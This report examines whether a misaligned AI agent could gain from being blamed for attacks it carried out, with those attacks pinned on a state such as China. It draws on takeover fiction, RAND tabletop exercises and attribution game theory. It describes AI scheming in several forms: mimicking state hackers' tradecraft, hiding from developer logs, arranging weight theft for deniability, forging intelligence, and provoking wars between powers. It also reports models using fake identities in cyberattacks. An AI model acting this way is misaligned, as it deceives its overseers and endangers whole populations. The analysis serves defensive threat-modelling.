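# Would a misaligned AI agent gain by being mistaken for a hostile state?

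## What is the scenario, and where does the idea come from?

AI safety researchers study how AI systems might come to act against the people who build and use them. Military strategists have long worried that a country might go to war over an attack it has blamed on the wrong enemy. The scenario in this report combines the two concerns. Suppose an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision, shuts down the power grid across the American Northeast in January. Investigators find malicious software in the control systems, and its methods resemble those of a hacking group that works for the Chinese military. American officials begin to discuss how to retaliate against China, although the Chinese government knew nothing about the attack.

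Being mistaken for a hostile state could both help and hurt a misaligned AI agent. A government that is threatening China over an attack is probably not looking for a rogue AI. But it is also on high alert, and its best investigators are examining every machine the attacker touched.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It is scheming when it deliberately hides its aims or actions from its overseers to pursue those aims. Plenty of misaligned behavior involves no scheming, because the system pursues the wrong aim openly. An escaped agent is an AI agent that acts on outside computers without authorization, even if the model still runs on its developer's own machines. Loss of control is a worse situation, in which the people responsible for a system can no longer stop or correct it.

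Other terms come from the investigation of hacking. Attribution is both the process of establishing who carried out an attack and the judgment that results. Misattribution means blaming the wrong party, whether or not anyone intended the error. To recognize a hacking group, investigators rely a good deal on its tradecraft, meaning its habitual tools, methods and targets. A false flag is an operation designed to look like someone else's work. If the attacker is an AI, investigators may also have developer logs, which are the records an AI company keeps of what its models did, on which machines and when. Containing an escaped agent would take joint action by developers, other companies and governments, together called the defenders.

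### Three ways a state could get the blame

In *deliberate mimicry*, the AI copies a state's tradecraft so that defenders blame that state. This is the hardest case for the AI because it has to know how the state's hackers behave and what investigators will look at, reproduce the pattern without slips, and hide its own habits. It also has to hide all this from its developer, whose logs could quickly expose the disguise, so mimicry always involves scheming. AI models have already shown a related but more modest behavior. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reports that a British government agency found models from two leading companies had, on their own, adopted fake identities to deceive people during cyberattacks. Posing as an invented person is much easier than posing as a military hacking unit that specialists have followed for years.

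*Unintended misattribution* happens when defenders mistakenly blame a state without any deception by the AI. The AI only needs to be able to do serious damage without leaving an obvious signature, because defenders may infer on their own that a state was responsible. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) states the premise behind that inference, which is that a physically damaging attack on infrastructure takes so much skill that perhaps only nation-states could manage it. Its example is the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which a Russian military unit cut power to more than 200,000 people for several hours. An investigator who holds that premise will look for a responsible government when a grid goes down. Once AI agents have the same skill, the premise is false, but investigators may still rely on it.

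There could be little evidence that the attacker was an AI agent acting on its own rather than a state. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that independent AI attackers might have few observable traits linking them to whoever designed or deployed them. The passage is about agents that governments or criminals use as proxies, but the same lack of clues would apply to an agent that nobody sent. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) goes further and warns that it could become impossible to attribute attacks confidently. It contrasts this with nuclear attacks, where satellites and forensics leave an attacker little chance of staying anonymous.

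That looks too strong as a description of the present. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's threat analysts examined the tools used in what the company calls the first such attack. They found that the tools gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. However, traces of an attack do not necessarily identify the attacker. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward, according to Robert Wright's (2026) article *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* in the newsletter NonZero. The company had failed to identify the attacker, but it had not misattributed the attack.

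An agent could also come to resemble a state unintentionally, while pursuing another goal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how an uncontrolled AI might borrow the methods of rogue states, and points to North Korea, which has taken billions through intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. The AI in that passage seeks money and leverage. It isn't trying to get North Korea accused, but an investigator who recognized the methods might accuse North Korea anyway.

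In *fabricated intelligence*, the AI feeds governments false evidence of a rival's plans or acts. It may not need to attack anything, but it does need access to channels that intelligence services trust and a good idea of what each government is already inclined to believe. Governments here mistake the AI's false evidence for a state's secrets, rather than mistaking the AI itself for a hostile state. The variant belongs with the other two because the intended result is still that one government turns on another while the AI goes unnoticed.

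### Cases that look similar

In all three variants the AI acts for itself, against its developer's wishes, unlike in attacks where a government uses AI as a tool. For example, in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its product Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, with the model carrying out 80 to 90% of the operation, according to the State of AI Report. Blaming the state is correct in such a case, however much of the work the AI did.

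Wright's own scenario comes closer. A group of people without government backing uses a powerful hacking agent, perhaps a commercial model whose safeguards they have defeated, to take down part of the American power grid. China hawks blame Beijing, citing circumstantial evidence from a think tank. An unwise president responds by taking down Chinese grids, China retaliates, and the conflict escalates to missiles and possibly nuclear weapons. Wright does not expect this within a year or two, but argues that even a small chance of war between nuclear powers justifies a serious effort to reduce it.

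When Wright first posted the idea, two people disagreed. Shashank Joshi, who covers Washington for *The Economist*, thought officials were unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack, and that if they did, the evidence suggested retaliation would stay limited. A well-known figure in AI policy, whom Wright does not name, replied that a government unsure whether China or a rogue AI had cut the power would not jump to a conclusion. Wright answers that both assume a president who appoints capable intelligence officials and listens to them. Wright calls this faith "rational actorism" and admits that the theory rests on two data points.

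In Wright's scenario, people use the AI for their own purposes, so it has no bearing on what an AI would gain. The later steps, from the accusation onward, would be the same whoever had attacked, so Joshi's objection applies to a misaligned AI as much as to a group of human hackers. If governments rarely retaliate on weak evidence, or retaliate and then stop, an AI that was counting on a war will not get one.

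### Provoked wars in stories of AI takeover

The idea that a machine might turn two powers against each other predates the modern field of AI safety. In the film *Terminator 2* (1991), the military computer Skynet fires on Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to wipe out its enemies in America. The missiles are American, so Russia would be mistaken about who decided to fire them. Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war between two powers that a third party sets off. In the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, James Johnson allows the third party to be a state or a nonstate actor. An AI with its own aims would be a new and unusual kind of nonstate actor.

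Research papers have mostly not explained how the scenario would work. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticizes prominent warnings about loss of control for not specifying how a misaligned agent would turn its aims into large-scale damage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that victims of a stealthy AI-driven attack might retaliate against an uninvolved third party, but they are discussing human attackers. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, come closer when discussing how an AI might take over. They imagine it releasing a pathogen under the guise of a terrorist attack or a natural pandemic. They call that story quite unlikely and add that such a capable system would probably have better plans, "perhaps first by instigating a great power conflict", but they don't explain how it would start the conflict.

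Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, describes the steps in a piece of fiction, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025). The AI, called U3, has secretly taken over the data centers of the company that built it. It is developing a biological weapon but expects submarines and sheltered pilots to survive the attack and strike the industrial bases it must build afterward. It expects to win that fight but wants better odds, so it sets out to make the United States and China weaken each other first.

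U3 first plants a message that leads an aide in the Chinese leadership's compound to prepare a memo about an invasion of Taiwan, and a CIA informant carries the memo away. U3 plants more clues, and after several weeks the CIA is confident that an invasion is three months off. U3 also feeds Beijing false reports that Washington plans to strike China's AI supply chains. Chinese leaders find this believable because the United States has been expanding its forces in the Pacific and producing more munitions. Clymer's remark that "lies have become realities" suggests how the two forgeries work together, since a country preparing for an imaginary attack looks to the other side like a country preparing to launch one. Then U3 imitates a commander's voice and orders an American warship to fire on a Chinese base. The president is as surprised as anyone but will not admit a mistake to voters, and Congress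 authorizes the use of force.

Within two weeks both countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles and worn down their fleets and airbases. U3 had also hoped for a nuclear war, but none breaks out, partly because security officials find the origins of the fighting suspicious. Once the pathogens spread, Washington and Beijing quickly reach an emergency treaty against their common enemy, so the hostility U3 created lasts only weeks. But when analysts later find what they take to be U3's bases, few missiles are left to fire at them. U3 gains more from this depletion of weapons than from any lasting confusion about who was to blame.

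Clymer calls the story "my worst nightmare", "not a prediction", and expects AI progress to be slower and easier to tame. Partway through, Clymer admits that a 22-year-old programmer is poorly placed to write the plans of a superhuman mind, and that the guesses are probably far off. U3 thinks up to a thousand times as fast as a human expert, and Clymer assumes it can easily do things that human hackers would find hard, such as breaking into military communications. The story shows what purpose provoking a war might serve, but Clymer assumes that it can be done.

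Other well-known scenarios make less use of the idea, and some conflict with it. In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a misaligned American AI persuades the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. The resulting arms race puts factories and robots under the AIs' direction, and is followed by a peace treaty that the AIs have secretly arranged to suit themselves. In this scenario the AIs benefit from fear between the two countries, but they avoid war because they do not want to fight each other. The American AI is also wary of risky moves while humans still have nuclear weapons and could stop it for good.

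A follow-up from the same group, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), comes closest to describing an AI that hides behind a state. An AI called Agent-4 fears that its developer will shut it down. If it copied out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and allow others to run it, it would have no alibi when caught. But Chinese attempts to steal weights are common, and Agent-4 helps to run the company's security, so it lets the next attempt succeed. This gives it computing power, a potential ally in China's leading AI and what the scenario calls "plausible deniability". The disguise is unusually good because Chinese hackers really did steal the model, and only Agent-4's help is hidden. The developer never notices the theft, so the alibi goes unused.

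Later in that scenario, Agent-4 does want a war. It and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. They spread anti-American narratives as governments grow desperate, and Iran attacks an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates with drones. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and stops there. Seeing this, the AIs judge that they probably cannot escalate the conflict far enough, so they bargain for a share of the universe instead. By then Washington knows that the AIs are directing much of what is happening, which makes restraint easier than it would be for a government that saw only Iran. Kokotajlo comments that the story might just as well have ended in a third world war.

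Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intends the killing. Their story of killing by an AI includes a world war, but the AIs in it announce that they have seized the internet, and people then fight over whether to obey. A different story involves deception by humans. Executives of a robotics company, in trouble for an unauthorized strike on a foreign country, covertly attack their own government's computers to distract it and make it more willing to fight the foreign country. The government traces the attack to the company and sends in the military.

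### What has to be true for the AI to gain

Whether a misaligned AI would gain from being mistaken for a hostile state depends on four questions. Does it benefit at all when people blame a state? Can it cause the mistake? Would the governments involved react in the way it needs? Would someone discover the mistake, and how soon?

An AI that plans a deception needs a favorable answer to every one of these questions. If the misattribution is unintended, the only question about ability is whether the AI can do the damage, because the defenders make the error themselves. But an AI that never planned on the error may be unable to use it, and has done nothing to keep the truth from coming out. The stories disagree most about the benefit. For Clymer's U3, it is the exhaustion of two armed forces. For Agent-4, it is first an alibi and then a chance at takeover, which never comes. In *AI 2027*, the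 AIs benefit from fear and avoid war.

The AI intrusions of 2026 offer direct evidence of what agents can do and how investigators discovered them. The evidence on what an AI would gain from being mistaken for a hostile state, and on how governments would respond to a false accusation, is mostly analogy. It comes from crisis exercises, game theory and the record of human hackers who tried to pass for someone else.

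## What do defenders do differently when they blame a state?

A false accusation against a government helps a misaligned AI only if it changes what the defenders do. In the example of the blackout in the American Northeast, suppose Washington has concluded that China was responsible, but the real attacker is an escaped agent that is still running on computers in several countries. What has the agent gained?

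Defenders who wrongly blame a state punish the state instead of the agent. Sanctions on Chinese officials or a counterattack on Chinese military networks would leave most copies of the agent untouched. Analysts busy tracing a Chinese hacking unit would also have less time to ask American AI companies whether one of their models has escaped.

That lost week could matter more with an AI than with human attackers. A hacking group has about as many members a week after an attack as it had before, but an agent that can copy itself may be on far more machines by then, and defenders have to find every copy to be rid of it. If the agent hasn't spread beyond its developer's machines, the developer can still switch it off a week late, and the delay adds only whatever damage the agent did in the meantime.

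The accusation could also turn governments against each other when they need to work together. American officials can press American companies to disconnect infected machines, but only Beijing can do that in China. A government that has just accused Beijing of an act of war will find it hard to ask for that help, and Beijing would have reason to suspect a trick. The agent would gain much more from a quarrel with China than from one with North Korea, which hosts few of the computers that an agent would want.

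All of this reasoning concerns a situation that has never occurred. The closest thing to evidence comes from exercises in which officials and analysts act out a crisis while observers take notes.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The most relevant exercise is Robot Insurgency, a scenario that RAND, an American research organization, ran four times over two months from spring 2025, with different players each time. It is part of a RAND series on crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, but it often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) reports the results.

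A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. In each of two turns, an expert briefs the players on events. The players then discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up and recommend to the president what to do.

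In turn 1, a massive cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power utilities. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and a fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The organizers name no culprit. In turn 2, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have no known motives and do not communicate.

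Fifty people took part across the four runs, and 17 were current or former government officials. Eleven of the officials played in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The third run had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. The fourth run is probably the best guide to how a real committee would argue, but Smith and colleagues mostly report the four runs together.

In every run, the players discussed who had most likely carried out the attack, and their preferred response depended on the answer. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they thought they might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent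 from spreading.

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking it for deep collaboration against an agent operating worldwide. Their view of who was to blame decided whether they would treat China as an enemy or as an urgently needed partner. This is the strongest support from any exercise for the idea that confusion is valuable to the AI.

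Officials would pursue the wrong party and start containment late whether they mistook the agent for terrorists or for China. But if they accused China, they would also lose it as a possible partner.

Once they knew the truth in turn 2, players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up before any crisis so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. They also wanted to attack the agent directly, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. An agent that defenders identify correctly can therefore expect governments to hunt it together, perhaps by drastic means, but blaming China delays that joint effort.

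Many players in the same discussions, however, thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, because the agents had already spread so far. An AI in that position has little left to gain from being mistaken for a state. Misdirection most helps an agent that defenders could still contain if they started right away, but such an agent may be too weak to launch an attack on this scale.

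### Responses that are right whoever attacked

The players looked for some "no-regret" responses, meaning steps worth taking whoever had attacked. These included strengthening cyberdefenses for critical infrastructure and for military assets such as command and communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and making plans to neutralize robots, drones and self-driving cars that could be dangerous.

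These steps would hurt an escaped agent even while Washington was blaming China. Isolating a data center cuts off any copies of the agent running inside it. Some containment would start on time, so the agent would gain less from the mistake than the simple argument suggests.

The size of the difference depends on whether officials could carry out these steps. In all four runs, players questioned whether the United States could shut down such systems on a wide scale. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. They also worried about the social and economic effects of emergency measures and asked for estimates of them. A government takes most of these steps at home, so copies of the agent in other countries would keep running.

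The list does not include asking every large AI developer to check its logs for models doing things nobody had asked them to do. This would take the government little effort, would be sensible whether the attacker was China, a terrorist group or an AI, and would offend no foreign government. The players came close to proposing it. They noted that AI expertise is mostly in private companies, and some suggested a partnership with AI labs so that the government could analyze the attackers' models quickly.

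Before turn 2, the players were in the position of a government that does not know whom to blame. Their reactions suggest that doubt alone has mixed effects for the AI. They said uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. They also feared that China or other states would exploit the crisis, and asked for ways to deter them. So some hostility toward China could arise without anyone accusing it of the attack.

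The designers of some other wargames expected restraint, though for a different reason. In three games reported in The Republic of Agora (2025), players faced a crisis at home and a crisis abroad at the same time. The designers expected players to choose a strong military response only after many deaths. They also thought the threat of quick escalation would restrain players more against a rival of nearly equal strength than against a country seen as less capable, such as Iran. The players disagreed about whether the American public needed to see a sharp blow against a foreign enemy. A committee could well hesitate to strike a powerful suspect and still rush to shut down its own vulnerable systems. This would be bad for an AI, which would get no fight between its opponents and might lose some of the machines it was using.

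A detail from the same wargames fits the diversion argument better. The players agreed that recovery at home had to come first, but in the China scenario they were eager to hand it to domestic agencies. If real officials did the same, the country's most senior people would concentrate on Beijing while others dealt with the damaged systems, where traces of the agent would be.

### Exercises that pose the problem differently

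Few other exercises leave the culprit's identity open as Robot Insurgency does. In Cyber Surprise, another scenario Girven lists in RAND's newsletter on the series, the players know that China holds the new capability. They can argue about how to respond to a rival, whereas the players of Robot Insurgency first had to argue about who the rival was. The scenarios also differ in other ways, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of what not knowing the culprit changes.

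Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same RAND method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Officials who know they face criminals have no reason to blame a foreign government, so these sessions provide little evidence about misattribution.

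The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held an exercise in Washington on April 8, 2025, which it describes in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). The players began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. The organizers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had achieved AGI. The players therefore suspected the AI before they received reasons to suspect a state, whereas the players in RAND's scenario start with an attack and learn about the AI later.

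That order matters because officials could abandon a correct suspicion. A lab might report that a model seems to be out of control, and everyone might then see a sign of foreign hacking and decide that the lab is the victim of a state. In its account, the institute does not say whether any players changed their minds this way. It describes the questions the teams struggled with, such as how to verify intelligence and what response would be proportionate, but not whom they blamed. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterward that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events.

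The institute ran two exercises that included elements of a loss-of-control incident. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) write in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that members of the institute's working group on AI risk believed policymakers lacked a general awareness of what loss of control was, and that the exercises were a way to check. They conclude that there is "a very real knowledge and perception gap" about the consequences of loss of control, but give no detailed results.

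If they are right, the gap makes unintended misattribution more likely, because officials who have never considered loss of control a real possibility will not suspect an AI. The gap should narrow as officials learn more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want to speed that up by tracking warning signs of loss of control the way intelligence agencies track signs of an impending attack.

### How far the results reach

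The central finding of Robot Insurgency is what players would do if China were guilty. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players thought it was, or whether any group recommended acting against China before learning the truth. The finding therefore does not show that an AI would benefit, because a committee that regards a Chinese attack as an act of war may still refuse to conclude that China attacked. The AI policy figure who answered Robert Wright predicted that an uncertain government would hold off in this way. The players' demand for faster attribution and their search for no-regret steps fit that prediction better than a rush to war.

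The exercise also could not measure how much a week of confusion hurts defenders. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the agents spread across the world whatever the players recommended in turn 1. A group that guessed correctly and isolated every suspect data center on the first day would have met the same situation in turn 2 as a group that prepared to fight China. Late containment plausibly helps the AI by giving it time to spread, but the scenario assumes that the spread happens either way.

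The game also made attribution easier than it would be in reality. The organizers told the players that uncontrolled agents were responsible, and the game treated this as settled. Real officials would hear it from an intelligence agency or an AI company, and some of them might already have publicly accused China. Even proof that the attacker was an AI agent would not clear China, because states can deploy agents too. The players recognized this and wanted ways to trace an agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from an intentional attack. To restore cooperation, officials would need to establish that nobody was directing the agents, which is probably harder than establishing that the attacker was an AI.

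Governments might also have trouble communicating with each other. Players in one run pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments could no longer rely on their usual channels. A correction from Beijing or an AI lab might then look like another forgery. For these reasons, a real mistake could last longer than the one week RAND allowed for it.

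Other features of the design may have made the players more alert to a rogue AI than real officials would be. They had accepted an invitation to a session about AGI, and in turn 1 the scenario already had them consider shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents, alongside military options against states. But they played in spring 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Because officials today can remember that case, some would think of an AI sooner than the players did.

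Nobody in Robot Insurgency played China, so the judgment that the responses were mutually exclusive reflects only the American side's view. Chinese officials might refuse to cooperate even if they weren't accused, or might offer help even if they were. The Institute for Security and Technology did have people play China in its exercise, which makes the lack of published detail about it more frustrating.

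Four runs are also very few. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, and their findings come from notes that RAND analysts reviewed for common themes. They don't report how many players favored each response. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of runs across all its scenarios in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games for two scenarios about economic and social disruption, which have had much more attention than the question of whom to blame.

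Above all, the AI in RAND's scenario did not disguise anything. The exercise therefore resembles unintended misattribution, except that the organizers did not name a culprit, whereas real investigators might have. If the AI had deliberately mimicked a state, the committee would have had evidence pointing to a particular country. Some players who were undecided in turn 1 might then have blamed China, or former intelligence officials at the table might have suspected the evidence because it was too neat. The results do not indicate which is more likely, or whether an AI could produce convincing evidence at all.

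RAND plans to run the scenario again, and in some future runs the players may be able to analyze and attribute the attack quickly. If those players turn to Beijing for help in turn 1, comparing their runs with the first four would give some idea of how much early attribution helps the defenders, and so how much confusion helps the AI. To test deception itself, the organizers would have to give the players false evidence against China in turn 1, then present the truth in turn 2 as a claim that some of them could reasonably reject.

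## When does it pay to hide behind another suspect?

False evidence against China would help an AI only if American officials acted on it, and their willingness to act depends on how often they think such evidence misleads. Economists use game theory to study choices like these, where each side's best move depends on what it expects from the other. In one relevant model, attackers hide behind each other to escape punishment. In another, a third party profits when two countries clash. Both models are about human attackers, so they apply to an AI only by analogy.

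### How a defender decides whom to punish

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a game between one defender and n possible attackers. With probability γ, one attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender then sees a signal, s, representing all the available evidence, such as the location of the servers and the style of the code. The signal is noisy, so the same evidence can turn up after attacks by different attackers, or when nobody has attacked. The defender then chooses whom to punish, if anyone.

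An attacker gains x by striking but loses 1 if the defender punishes it. Because the loss from punishment is fixed at 1, x measures how much the attacker wants the prize compared with how much it fears punishment. The defender loses K from any attack. It recovers part of this, y, by punishing the guilty party, but gets y − 1, which is always a loss, by punishing an innocent one. The players know their own x or y but not each other's.

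The defender punishes suspect i when

y(i) > 1 − b(i, s)

where b(i, s) is the probability, given the evidence, that i attacked. The right-hand side is therefore the probability that i is innocent. A defender with a y of 0.25 punishes only if it is more than 75% sure. It works out b with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

b(i, s) = (γ/n) × p(i) × q(s | i) ÷ P(s)

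Here p(i) is the probability that i attacks when it has the opportunity, q(s | i) is the probability that an attack by i produces the evidence s, and P(s) is the overall probability of seeing s. So a suspect's reputation, p, matters as well as the forensic evidence, q.

An attacker strikes when

x(i) > the sum, over all signals s, of [q(s | i) − q(s | nobody)] × r(i, s)

where r(i, s) is the probability that the defender punishes i after seeing s. The right-hand side is how much an attack raises i's risk of punishment. The risk is not zero to begin with, because the defender sometimes punishes i when nobody has attacked.

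Baliga and colleagues separate three kinds of error a defender can make. In a false alarm, the defender sees evidence of an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russians seemed to be breaking into its voter database, but the intruders were testers hired by the Michigan Democratic Party. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. When the Stuxnet worm made Iran's centrifuges malfunction, Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or sabotage. In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 American investigators first attributed break-ins at military networks to Iraq, but three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel were responsible.

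An AI can be mistaken for a hostile state whether or not it is deliberately imitating one. It could also cause a false alarm by fabricating intelligence about an attack that never happened.

### Why one attacker shelters the others

Suppose Russia starts attacking more often. The defender becomes readier to blame Russia for any attack that is hard to trace, and so less ready to blame anyone else. The other attackers can now hide behind Russia, and because they run a smaller risk of being blamed, they attack more often too. This effect is limited because suspicion is relative. If every attacker doubled its rate of attack, each would be at least as suspect as before, so none would be better hidden.

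Several governments already have long records of hacking, which would give an escaped agent cover even if it disguised nothing. Baliga and colleagues point out that if a defender assumed every attack came from the most aggressive suspect, a quieter one could attack with impunity. This would hold even if the quieter suspect didn't intend the misattribution.

A state could also hide behind AI agents. As officials learn to suspect AI agents, they become less sure that a government is behind any given attack, so a state could attack a power grid and let a rogue AI take the blame. Defenders therefore cannot solve the problem simply by becoming quicker to suspect AI.

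In an extension of the game, one attacker can imitate the others. Other things being equal, it most often imitates a suspect that attacks frequently, whose attacks are easy to notice and identify, and whose methods are easy to copy. If a suspect's own attacks nearly always point to it, a defender who sees its style will be confident that it is guilty. Russian hackers' use of North Korean and Iranian cover fits this pattern.

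But the more often an impostor copies one suspect, the less the defender trusts evidence against that suspect. Baliga and colleagues think this may help explain why Washington was so reluctant to retaliate for intrusions from Chinese internet addresses in the 2000s. China's reputation gave other attackers a reason to use Chinese computers. Such distrust is no great problem for an AI that only wants to stay hidden, because an unresolved argument about China still keeps attention away from it, but it matters much more if the AI needs Washington to retaliate.

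### An attacker that profits from the punishment

Baliga and colleagues assume that an attacker neither gains nor loses when the defender punishes another suspect. That is reasonable for a spy who has stolen the plans for a fighter jet and wants to avoid the consequences, but it may be wrong for a misaligned AI. If Washington punishes China, the AI could gain if the two countries stop cooperating or use up weapons, as in Clymer's story.

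The attack rule needs one more term to allow for this. Let g be what the AI gains if the defender punishes the state. The AI then attacks when

x + g × (rise in the chance that the defender punishes the state) > rise in the chance that the defender punishes the AI

If g is zero, this is the original rule. If g is large, the AI has a reason to attack even when the attack itself brings it nothing (x is zero). But g could also be negative, because a war might destroy the chips and power supplies that the AI needs.

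The extra term changes which outcomes benefit the attacker. A thief does best when nobody notices the theft, but an AI that wants a state punished gains nothing from an attack that goes unnoticed or leaves officials too unsure to punish anybody. It would also prefer to frame the government whose punishment it valued most over the one that offered the safest cover.

Baliga describes this kind of attacker in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), remarking that anyone hoping to trigger a war between the United States and China has every reason to make a hack look Chinese. The 2020 game cannot show whether a war would follow, because it ends when the defender retaliates. Baliga and colleagues speculate about a longer game in which the wrongly punished country gets a turn. It might hit back, and the fighting might spread. If it couldn't tell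 who had hit it, it might instead do nothing, and the misattribution would stop the conflict from growing.

### When provocation works

A third party does profit from conflict in an earlier model by Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. Two leaders each choose between a hawkish action, such as sending troops to a border, and a dovish one. The payoffs to a leader are:

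| | Rival is hawkish | Rival is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is hawkish** | −c | μ − c |
| **Leader is dovish** | −d | 0 |

The cost of aggression, c, differs between leaders, and each knows only their own. The gain from taking advantage of a peaceful rival is μ, and the loss from being caught unprepared by a hawkish one is d. A leader who thinks the rival will be hawkish with probability p does better to be hawkish when

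μ − c + (d − μ) × p > 0

The leader's choice depends mostly on whether d is larger than μ. In an invented example where d is 3, μ is 1 and c is 2, the leader arms out of fear, turning hawkish once the chance of a hawkish rival passes one half. If d is 1 and μ is 3, with c still 2, the leader is hawkish only while that chance is *below* one half, and backs down from a rival who looks dangerous.

The provocateur in the model belongs to one of the two countries, knows how its own leader leans, and can send a message that everybody sees. It wants its own leader to be hawkish and the rival to be dovish. Baliga and Sjöström's main example is the December 2001 attack on the Indian Parliament by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI. India mobilized for war. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, who had been trying to suppress militant groups, moved troops from the Afghan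 border to the Indian one. The conflict relieved the pressure on the militants. An escaped AI agent would hope that a quarrel between Washington and Beijing would relieve the pressure on it in much the same way.

Provocation works only if the leaders arm out of fear, that is, if d is larger than μ. The leader on the provocateur's side must also be what Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012) describes as dovish, but not too dovish. A committed hawk would be aggressive anyway, so a provocation would only put the rival on guard. A committed dove would not respond. A leader in between prefers peace but will turn hawkish if the rival seems about to. After a provocation, the rival expects this leader to turn hawkish and does the same, and both leaders end up worse off than if the provocateur did not exist.

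A provocateur that doesn't know which kind of leader it is dealing with takes a risk. It is more likely to gain when tension is already high. When tension is low, it may provoke the rival while its own leader stays peaceful.

The leaders could defeat the provocateur by ignoring it, but both would have to do so. Neither can easily trust the other's promise to ignore it, because every leader, however aggressive, wants the rival to stand down. Domestic politics makes restraint harder still, which Baliga and Sjöström model as a reward for a leader who looks tough after a provocation. If the reward is large enough and some technical conditions hold, no equilibrium remains in which the leaders ignore the provocateur.

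Everyone in this model knows who the provocateur is and what it wants. Its message still carries information because it sends the message only when its own leader will respond, since it doesn't want to rouse the rival without that response. But a misaligned AI that wanted *both* sides to be hawkish would send the message every time, so leaders who knew this would learn nothing from it and could ignore it. An AI known to want a war therefore could not start one by this kind of signaling alone. It would have to hide its part and make the provocation look like a government's own decision.

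Baliga and Sjöström say that provocateurs gain extra power when others cannot tell their acts from those of a country's leaders, but they leave that case out of their 2012 model, where the provocateur profits from a clash and isn't hidden. The 2020 game has hidden attackers, but they don't profit from a clash. The AI in question would be hidden and hoping to profit from one.

### A worked example

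Some invented numbers show how a disguise would affect an investigation, and what could undo it. Suppose investigators have three suspects for the blackout in the American Northeast: a particular state, a criminal group and an AI acting on its own. Before examining the malicious software, they put the chances at 60%, 35% and 5%. They then find the state's usual tools. They think the chance of finding these would be 50% if either the state or an AI attacked, and 5% if criminals did.

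Using Bayes' rule, they multiply each suspect's starting probability, or prior, by the chance of seeing the evidence if that suspect attacked. This gives 0.30 for the state, 0.0175 for the criminals and 0.025 for the AI. They divide each figure by the total, 0.3425, to get the new probabilities. They then find a developer log that is 50 times more likely to exist if an AI attacked than if either of the others did, so they multiply the AI's figure by 50 and divide each figure by the new total.

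| Suspect | Before the evidence | After finding the state's tools | After finding the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 60% | 88% | 19% |
| Criminals | 35% | 5% | 1% |
| AI | 5% | 7% | 80% |

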